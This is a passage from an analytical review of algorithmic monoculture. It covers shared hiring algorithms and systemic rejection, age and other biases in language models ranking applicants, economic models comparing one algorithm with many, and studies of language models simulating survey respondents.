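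To study systemic rejection, Bommasani's team had to decide which fictitious applications belonged to the same person. They grouped applications that shared a name and the other traits under study, such as age group, college degree and club membership. The rejection rates were then close to those expected if the decisions were independent. For example, 3.2% of people who made ten applications got no reply, compared with an expected 6.4%, a difference of about four people out of 124. Across all numbers of applications, the deviations were no larger than chance would produce.

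The fictitious applicants had a 76% chance of rejection on each application, compared with 42% for the people screened by pymetrics. Yet those who made ten applications were no more likely to be rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejection at pymetrics may be specific to relying on one vendor, and Stanford HAI's summary presents the contrast as a sign that market concentration matters.

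But the design of the experiment made independence very likely, whatever software the companies used. Kline and colleagues drew a new work history at random for each application, so two applications under the same name usually listed different previous jobs and a different school. The fictitious applicants therefore had no lasting strengths or weaknesses that multiple employers could notice.

Applicants' names and other fixed traits affected their chances, but not by enough to matter here. Suppose half of the applicants have a 25.1% chance of being contacted each time they apply and half have a 23.0% chance. After four applications, 33.31% will not have been contacted. If everyone had the average chance, the figure would be 33.27%. No experiment of this size could detect this difference.

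The experiment also excluded the kind of screening that pymetrics does. Some companies required personality tests or other assessments, but Kline and colleagues filled in the answers in advance so that their applicants would pass. Even if all 108 companies had used the same vendor's test, no fictitious applicant would have failed it, and the results would still have looked independent.

Real applicants differ, and this alone can produce systemic rejection. Suppose half of all applicants have a 17% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 67% chance. The average is 42%, as at pymetrics. After four applications, 10% will have been rejected by all four employers ((0.17⁴ + 0.67⁴) ÷ 2), which matches the observed figure, even though each employer decided separately. The differences between applicants could reflect real ability or a shared test that misjudges the same people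 at every employer.

The comparison therefore confirms that the baseline works when applicants are interchangeable, but it does not show how often employers with separate methods would all reject the same real person. To measure that, researchers would need to follow people who apply both to companies that share a vendor and to companies that don't.

Some of the excess at pymetrics almost certainly comes from sharing. No short game measures a trait perfectly, and the vendor carries any error in the results from one application to the next, whereas an employer that ran its own test would make a separate error. The researchers could not determine how much of the excess this explains, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Bana tells Smith that employers should ideally let a random selection of applicants through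 the first stage and see how they do, which would show whether the software's rejections were mistakes.

### Ten language models as recruiters

Unlike the pymetrics data, an experiment can vary an applicant's apparent race, sex or age while keeping the qualifications the same. Bone and colleagues did this in their study of ten language models, described earlier, taking the racially distinctive names from Kline's experiment.

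The study took job titles, skills and degrees from large databases of vacancies and online career profiles, and combined them into realistic vacancies and applicants for 76 occupations that usually require a degree. Each occupation had ten pairs of applicants. One applicant in each pair appeared in eight versions, covering every combination of Black or White, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Each model chose between the two applicants 20 times per version, with the order reversed half the time because models may favour whichever applicant comes first. This gave 121,600 choices for each base model and the same number for each post-trained model.

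Exclusion here means losing to the rival in at least nine of the ten models, a measure adapted from the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all versions | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded, least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Excluded, most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Average penalty for older applicants | 2.1 points | 5.7 points |
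| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose applicants with earlier graduation dates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The base models already had a smaller age penalty, which post-training increased by 3.6 points, though Bone and colleagues call the bias new. Kline and colleagues had found a penalty of only 0.6 points for applicants over 40, but the results are not directly comparable because human employers contacted a much smaller share of applicants than the models chose. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over one vendor's screening software, also includes a claim of age discrimination.

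The employers favoured applicants with White names, but the post-trained models were, on average, about one point more likely to choose an applicant with a Black name than an otherwise identical applicant with a White name. The models also favoured women by about three points. An audit that tested only for the familiar biases against Black and female applicants would have missed the models' largest and most consistent bias.

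Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, so a larger share of people are excluded because of their group. But the most affected group went from 2.9 to 1.8 times as likely to be excluded as the least affected, because exclusion rose for every group.

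The 17.3% figure does not predict how many people would be unable to find work, because every choice is between two applicants and one of them has to lose. If all ten models were perfectly accurate and always agreed, they would exclude half of all applicants. Each excluded applicant also lost to only one rival and might have beaten another.

Exclusion rates also vary greatly with how the question is asked. In a second test, Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10. Exclusion rates across groups then ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for base models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse, but post-training increased the age penalty by less than a tenth of a point. The direction of the age bias is therefore better established than its effect on applicants' chances of getting a job.

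The invented profiles were also much less detailed than real résumés. Each gave only a name, one job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and a few skills. If two candidates had the same job title but one graduated 20 years earlier, a model might infer that the older graduate had progressed more slowly. A full work history could confirm or correct that inference. An employer who uses it may still be discriminating by age, but a fix would have to address how the model judges careers as well as how it responds to dates.

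All ten were open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (adjustable internal weights), small enough to run on a single specialised chip. The larger commercial models that many employers use may have different biases and may agree with one another more often or less often than these ten did.

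## Is one algorithm everywhere worse than many?

More pymetrics applicants failed everywhere they applied than would have if the decisions had been independent. Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern wrongs the people it affects and whether employers would make better choices with separate algorithms.

### When a silly rule becomes a wrong

Suppose a manager rejects every applicant who uses a certain font, and the firm loses good staff as a result. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that such a rule doesn't, by itself, wrong the rejected applicants. It would if the font stood in for race, or if the firm had promised to judge applicants on other grounds. Otherwise the firm is only pursuing its own aims badly, and it has no duty to applicants to do better.

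Creel and Hellman thought this changes when a whole sector applies the same rule. An applicant rejected by the rule then loses access to an important part of life, and a loss that large needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, because it doesn't even serve the employers. A rule that predicts good work has some justification, though perhaps not enough if the exclusion is severe. Machine learning can easily produce arbitrary rules. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to get poor ratings, a model may mark down everyone who went there. The model could pass every standard test of fairness between races and sexes and still misjudge the same people each time.

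Hedden and Raghavan summarise a later, unpublished paper in which Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is acceptable only if nobody subject to it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. She favours having each firm randomise some of its decisions. In her abstract for a 2025 talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, she asks whether excluding even a small number of people is unfair, and whether the unfairness depends on any correlation with bias.

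Jain and colleagues, including Creel, use a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams to make a broader complaint. In his imaginary society, warriors get all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were accurate and every child had the same training from birth, people with other talents would have only one route to a good life. The team argues that a bottleneck this severe needs loosening even when the test itself is legitimate. They also warn that looking at one decision at a time makes fairness seem zero-sum, when a society could create more routes.

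### How many people go without

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared hiring algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many do. Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders. C gets no job in the two that put C last, so C's risk is one in three.

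If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out when Firm 1 puts A or B first, as it does in four of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers the other of those two to C, as it does in three of its six. That happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one in three.

Separate rankings can still leave C without a job, even if no firm dislikes C. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. If each firm ranks a different person first, C could come second in all 90 rankings and still be out of work.

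Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, explain why the same number of applicants get jobs whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Suppose two firms together have jobs for 36% of applicants. If they share a score, both set a threshold that 36% pass, and everyone who passes gets two offers. If their scores are unrelated, each must set a higher threshold that only 20% pass, because 36% of applicants will then pass at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The earlier example of three banks gave a different result because it held each bank's error rate and threshold fixed.

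In practice the totals could differ a little. Hedden and Raghavan note that firms that rank candidates the same way may all compete for the same people and leave some jobs unfilled.

### Who goes without

Even if the number of people left without a job stays the same, most of them could come from one group. Hedden and Raghavan examine the most extreme case, in which every member of a group is left without a job, and find that whether one algorithm is worse than many depends on assumptions about the algorithms.

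If rankings are random, a shared algorithm and separate algorithms are equally likely to exclude a whole group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, the chance that a particular group of ten all go without jobs is about one in 17 trillion in either case. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms might not. If no algorithm ranks a whole group at the bottom, a shared algorithm cannot exclude one, but separate algorithms still can. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, and B gets no job even though neither firm ranked B last.

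Hedden and Raghavan think none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others. But the critics have a stronger case if the concern is a milder harm than total exclusion, such as an uneven split of jobs between groups. Suppose each vendor's model is equally likely to favour either of two equally qualified groups, and gives the favoured group 60% of the jobs. If every employer uses the same model, the split is certain to be 60/40. If many employers choose models independently, the biases roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out if the models disfavoured the same group, as all ten post-trained language models disfavoured older applicants.

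Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people out of work year after year, since any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance. When a shared ranking puts different people at the bottom, different people miss out, but separate rankings can change and still leave out the same people. If both firms in the last example reversed their rankings the following year, they would hire A and C again.

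### When the number of places can change

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to college places and loans, whose supply they treat as roughly fixed. That assumption fits colleges, which have limited seats, better than lenders. A lender that refuses only the loans it expects to lose money on has no quota to fill. If banks behave this way, the earlier arithmetic for three banks still holds, and independent errors shut out far fewer good borrowers than a shared score does. The totals would be equal only if the banks had a fixed sum to lend and adjusted their thresholds until they had lent it all.

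Independent errors also give risky borrowers more chances to get a loan. If three banks each wrongly approve 10% of these borrowers, 10% can get a loan when the banks share a score, but 27% can when the scores are independent (1 − 0.9³). Banks that noticed the losses might tighten their thresholds, and good borrowers would then lose part of what they had gained from independent scores.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. In medicine, some resources are in fixed supply and others are not. A second kidney equation might let more patients join the transplant list, but it would not add any kidneys. Where clinics have spare capacity for lung scans, however, a score that understates one person's cancer risk at every clinic makes that person miss a useful scan, and nobody else gains one. Hedden and Raghavan concede only one clear exception, film awards. Every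 jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking could leave more actors without a prize, though Hedden and Raghavan expect later juries to choose differently to keep an audience.

The first stage of hiring also had no fixed number of places, since the pymetrics software recommended everyone above a set score. The systemic rejection that Bommasani and colleagues observed at that stage may therefore not have changed the number of people in work. Creel would still object, because she thinks applicants have a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them.

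Hedden and Raghavan compare this to claiming that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence. They also accept that human attention might be valuable in itself, which would be some reason to spread it more evenly. But they think such attention is worth little to a person who doesn't get the job and never learns that anyone read the application. They therefore study a market in which algorithms do all the hiring. That leaves out one reason screening matters, which is that a recruiter who sees an unusual application may overrule the score.

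### Better for each firm, worse for both

A shared algorithm may select worse employees even if it leaves the same number of people without jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2026 defence. In the 2021 paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm uses either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

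Suppose there are two equally good candidates and one weak one. An evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 10% of the time, second 20% and last 70%. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 2% of the time, second 27% and last 71%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
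|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.0% | 14.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 14.5% chance of hiring the weak candidate, compared with 14.0% if both had kept their evaluators. The algorithm rarely ranks the weak candidate first, but the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, which is the weak candidate 27% of the time. An independent evaluator choosing between the two remaining people would pick the weak one only about 20% of the time.

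Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can occur for evaluators of any accuracy, under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a committee that has two vacancies. After filling one, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and make a new ranking than to hire its runner-up.

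They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down. Earlier warnings compared a shared algorithm to a single crop that is vulnerable to one disease. In this model, the shared algorithm does harm even while working normally. However, the harm in the example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it.

### A market with many firms

Peng and Garg found a much larger advantage for separate evaluations when there are many firms. In their model, each applicant has a true value v that all firms want to know, but each firm sees only v plus random noise. Applicants have their own preferences among firms. The outcome is a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches.

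With a shared algorithm, an applicant gets a job if

v + X > cutoff

where X is the noise in the one shared estimate. With m separate evaluations, the applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough, so the condition is

v + max(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ) > cutoff

with a higher cutoff than before. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A single estimate can easily put a weak applicant above a strong one. But with 25 estimates, almost everyone's best one is close to the maximum, averaging v + 0.46. The best estimates therefore put applicants in nearly the right order. As the number of firms grows, the chance of a job approaches 100% for applicants good enough to deserve one of the available places and zero for the rest. No firm has shared any information, and each firm's own ranking may still be poor.

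By contrast, a shared algorithm's errors do not shrink as more firms use it. Firms that share an algorithm miss more strong applicants than firms that evaluate separately, and hire weaker ones instead. This supports a narrower version of the critics' complaint, that a shared algorithm excludes more people who should have been hired.

The result requires noise with few extreme values, such as noise that follows a bell curve. Hedden and Raghavan report that Peng and Garg later proved the opposite for noise with frequent extreme values. With such noise, the most favorable of many estimates mostly reflects luck, and as the number of estimates grows, the market's performance approaches that of choosing at random.

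For applicants, a shared algorithm has some advantages. Everyone it approves has offers from all the firms, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. An applicant may therefore face a trade-off between a better chance of the ideal job and a better chance of any job. Extra applications also make no difference under a shared algorithm, whereas separate evaluations favour people who can afford to apply widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, which students use to apply to multiple US colleges, showing that those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Separate evaluations also become less accurate if some applicants apply much more widely than others, because firms can mistake persistence for quality.

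Peng and Garg's model assumes that every firm wants the same qualities. They expect a shared algorithm to do worse where firms want different qualities. Their results do not address racial or socioeconomic bias.

### A limit on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper) studies firms that can choose whether to share an algorithm, unlike those in Peng and Garg's comparison. The price of anarchy is the total value of the people hired under the best possible choice of rankings, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm could gain by changing only its own choice. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and rankings, provided the rankings are reasonably well behaved, so firms that choose selfishly still achieve at least half of the best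 total.

The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into two sets. The first set contains those whom earlier firms have already hired in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium total includes their value. The second contains those still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could get at least the value of its own hires in this second set, on average, by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium total must be at least the value of the second set. One of the two sets accounts for at least half of the best total, so the equilibrium total is at least half of the best total.

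Another example in the paper shows that the limit cannot be lower. One candidate is worth 1, a second is worth slightly less, and a great many others are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order. Another reliably places the two valuable candidates high enough for the firms to hire both. Each firm prefers the first ranking because the firm wants a chance at the best candidate, but together the firms then almost always miss the second. As the number of firms grows, the loss approaches half.

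This guarantee is weaker where a ranking is systematically biased. It requires that a ranking be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, with everyone else's position held fixed. If the right order is only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

At δ = 0.5, the ranking can be twice as likely to reverse a pair as to order it correctly, and the guaranteed share falls from 50% to 20%. If bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

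Hedden and Raghavan find the result reassuring because it suggests that firms will look for independent information when they benefit from it. But losing up to half the value would still be serious, and the comparison is only with the best use of the available rankings. If every vendor sells a poor ranking, firms can hire badly even when the ratio is close to 1. The total also counts only employees' value to employers, so it doesn't measure harm to rejected applicants.

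### One algorithm that averages many

On accuracy, Hedden and Raghavan mainly answer that a shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms hired the best people when they shared an algorithm that averaged all their estimates. They did slightly worse with separate evaluations, and worse still with a shared algorithm that used one estimate. Averaging did best because every decision used all the information, whereas a firm with its own evaluation used only a small part.

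Averaging 25 independent estimates would reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. But real errors overlap. With a correlation of 0.65, about what Kim and colleagues estimated for language models scoring résumés, the noise would fall only to about 0.41. The same overlap would weaken the advantage of separate evaluations, so it doesn't favour either side.

Averaging may also be impractical, because an employer would have to ask every hiring manager for their judgement, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A combined score might make fewer mistakes than an ordinary one, but it could still misjudge an applicant, and every firm would then repeat the mistake.

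Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a shared algorithm may be that it fails to explore. If a platform always recommends whoever looks best so far, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get another chance. Separate systems are less likely to all overlook the same person. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems chose better people over time than an ordinary shared one, even though firms with the same ranking had to hire different people. A shared system that pooled all the firms' initial information did even better. Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms already deliberately experiment with lower-ranked options.

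### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are factual, and researchers could find out whether lenders make more loans when they use different scores, how closely employers' errors match, and whether the same applicants miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that move towards or away from a shared algorithm, because their argument rests on models. Part of Creel's argument is also factual, because it requires a cheap alternative that reduces exclusion.

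How a society should distribute mistakes depends on values as well as evidence. Suppose one system keeps the same 100 capable people out of work for ten years, and another keeps 1,000 capable people out for one year each. Under either system, people lose a total of 1,000 years of work. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment harms health and makes later interviews less likely, which is a factual reason to prefer the second system. Someone who thinks it unfair for a few people to bear the whole burden would prefer it even without that research.

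People also disagree about whether having had a chance matters to someone who ends up with nothing. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires giving people with unequal claims to something unequal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure about this, and suggest that fairness may only require choosing the people with the strongest claims. They add that Broome's view would not always favour separate algorithms. If two candidates deserved chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first for certain would leave each candidate's chance 10 percentage points from what they deserved, while a coin toss would leave it 40 points away.

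Both sides allow that a single algorithm need not always exclude the same people, so they are closer on this point than they seem. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They accept that this society offers plenty of opportunity, and conclude that a variety of algorithms is valuable only if it gives different people real chances. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared algorithm could use randomness or tailor its results to each firm.

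## Do language models flatten the groups they describe?

A system can reduce variety even when it isn't choosing between applicants. Researchers and companies now ask language models to answer as members of a group instead of surveying real members. The models' answers may vary far less than real people's do, or reflect how outsiders imagine the group.

### How a simulated survey works

In a method social scientists call silicon sampling, a researcher writes a persona, such as "a 68-year-old Black woman in Georgia who finished high school and votes Democratic". The researcher then gives a language model the persona and a survey question with its answer options, and tells it to reply as that person. After repeating this for perhaps 1,000 personas, chosen to match the population's mix of ages, races and other traits, the researcher counts the answers as a pollster would. Social scientists test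 the method by comparing the counts with a survey of real people.

The simulation can get a group's average answer wrong, or get the average right but leave out most of the disagreement within the group. Even if the numbers look plausible, the reasons and experiences it describes may be ones that outsiders attribute to the group.

Suppose a city asks 100 residents to rate a plan to close the centre to cars, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a researcher simulates the same survey.

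| Answer | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 96 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance | 2.7 | 0.04 |

Because the averages match, a test that compared only them would miss that the real city's residents are bitterly split while the simulated residents barely care. Total variation distance detects this difference by measuring the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets of counts to match, which here is 0.86.

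### Early matches and early warnings

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the language model GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The model's predictions matched 90% of these people's votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Votes are easy to predict because most Americans vote for the party they identify with. Verasight also points out that a model's training data may have included text about past elections and polls, so a test on them can't show whether the model can predict votes or has memorized the results.

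Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' opinions with those of US demographic groups and found substantial differences. Describing a group in the prompt reduced these differences only modestly. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recounts that people aged 65 or older were among the groups the models represented worst by default.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate each persona's feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the national election survey, but individual ratings varied much less between personas than between survey respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the links between personal traits and ratings also differed from those in the survey. A researcher who wanted to know which people dislike a group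 could therefore be misled even when the average was right. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, which makes such a study hard to repeat.

### Portraits by outsiders

None of these comparisons shows whose view of a group the model has learned. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while others from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then prompted four language models to answer as a member of the same group, and collected 100 answers from each source.

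Participants answered most questions in their own words. To compare the answers, the researchers used software that turned each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They counted it as misportrayal if a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own accounts. They measured closeness in six ways, which gave 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

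When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people. On two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. Generation Z and women were also above half. The pattern was not consistent for the other identities, or for tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. The six measures all used the same answers, so 23 of 24 comparisons is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

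In one answer written as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 linked the person's views on immigration to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues compare such answers to studies in which researchers blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness instead of asking blind people about their lives.

The loss of variety was far more general, with nearly every model giving less varied answers than real people did, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models' answers about being non-binary often described having one's pronouns ignored, as if every non-binary person used "they". One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

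### Have the errors shrunk?

Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models can estimate some averages well but still understate how much people differ. These tests mostly use fixed answer options, so they cannot show whether newer models still portray groups as outsiders see them.

Language models' average answers can be close to the real ones on familiar questions. In a 2025 test by Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), language models missed the real figures for approval of President Trump and congressional voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a later system came within about two points on both, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

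The most useful tests record predictions before the real answers exist. Verasight did this for 14 US Senate races in 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how 1,000 personas in each state would vote. Five weeks before the election, the simulation's estimates of the winning margin were typically off by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. The simulation had nine winners right, one fewer than the polls. Fourteen races are too few to establish such a small difference, and Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in polls doing better. But the company also helped the simulation by adjusting its personas to fit the 2024 results.

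Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered their predictions before a survey in and around Baltimore. They had GPT-4.1 simulate 1,271 people who had taken the previous year's survey, using each person's demographic details and 258 earlier answers. They then compared its predictions for 22 new questions with answers from 1,161 residents. The simulated answers varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among real residents. Half of the predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but some were much less accurate. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when the real figure was 37.5%.

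Fine-tuning the model on earlier rounds of the survey made it better at predicting which questions would divide people most, but the model still underestimated how divided they were.

A model can match a group's average answers and still get their spread badly wrong. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated an unpublished experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles. Some models matched the average choices well, but their spread of answers was further from the real one than that of a simple baseline built from the human data. Prompting the models to reason explicitly made the match steadily worse.

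### Exaggerated and missing differences

Tests have produced conflicting results on whether simulations exaggerate the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report for the Pew Research Center, concludes that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another part of the Pew report, reports that simulated surveys also tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate test, by contrast, the simulation usually got the direction of group differences right but made them too small. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

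Both results can come from the same loss of variety. A model that always gives the most likely answer can widen a gap between groups, as the loan cutoff described earlier did, but it can also hide one. If 80% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, the model will show 100% support in both, and the 20-point gap disappears. Verasight avoided this problem by using probabilities instead of single answers, but probabilities can still shrink a gap if they are too close to 50%. If the model estimates 70% and 30% where the truth is 90% and 10%, the groups will look more alike than they are.

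The Baltimore results also depended on which groups the researchers compared. When the model ranked questions by how much city and county residents differed, its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the real one. The correlation was 0.68 for Black and White residents, and only 0.08 for conservatives and liberals. The last figure partly reflects how small the real political differences were on these mostly local questions. When Bafna and colleagues randomly split the real residents into two halves, the two halves' rankings of questions by political difference had a correlation of only 0.35.

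### Would more personal detail help?

A short description leaves out most of what makes people differ, so some developers build a "digital twin" of each person from interviews or long questionnaires. An early project interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each. On questions from a national survey, the twins had a relative accuracy of 85%, meaning that they matched people's answers 85% as often as people gave the same answers again two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin with this relative accuracy would match 68% of them.

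Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check how far they overlapped with the test questions. They built their own twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, if the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

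| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers hardly improved accuracy over demographic facts alone, though they helped the model rank people relative to one another. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 leaves about 96% of the variation between people unexplained. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave from demographics alone than to the real person's answers, which suggests that the model was still relying on group stereotypes.

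GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the questionnaires did no better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also estimate that an average based on the twins was about as accurate as one from a survey of ten people.

People's own survey answers seem to help most when they are closely related to the question being studied. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that, on all four scales it tested, simulated people built from survey answers about retirement varied more than those built from demographics. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), leading models improved substantially when they received real answers from the same survey. Researchers who use this approach still have to survey some people.

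A simulation with the right spread could still combine opinions in unrealistic ways. For example, it might correctly estimate the share of people who are religious and the share who support higher taxes, but link the two views too strongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites recent work in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. In another study it cites, a conventional statistical model did as well as the best respondents simulated with language models.

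### Where the flattening comes from

One proposed cause is that some groups wrote little of the models' training text. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's people have never used the internet. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which fits this explanation. They were also more accurate for political moderates, which may have a simpler cause. A model whose answers cluster around the middle of a scale will be more accurate for moderates even if its training text covers everyone equally.

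A shortage of text cannot fully explain why models portray groups as outsiders see them, because people write a great deal about some of these groups. Online text seldom states its author's race or disability. A passage containing the words "a blind person" may well come from someone sighted, so a prompt with those words can lead the model to draw on text about blind people instead of text by them. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by replacing labels such as "Black man" with distinctive names such as "Darnell Pierre", since names often appear beside an author's own writing. Answers for Black men and women usually became more like those of real group members, though not in every model. The change helped less for White men and women, and it does not suit most disabilities, which names do not reveal.

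Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the way models learn to continue text, which rewards likely wording. But that alone should not remove disagreement. If 60% of relevant passages support a policy and the model gives "support" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q is 0.6, so a model that minimizes it preserves the 60/40 split. More of the narrowing seems to come from post-training, which also made language models more uniform in the hiring experiment described earlier.

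In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the original and post-trained versions of three models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times. The table gives the total variation distance between the models' answers and the requested proportions, averaged over five tasks.

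| Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In a fourth model, OLMo-2, the distance could be measured after each stage of training. It rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training without instructions did not have this effect. A version of Qwen trained on trillions more words and symbols, much of it computer code, had a distance of only 0.17.

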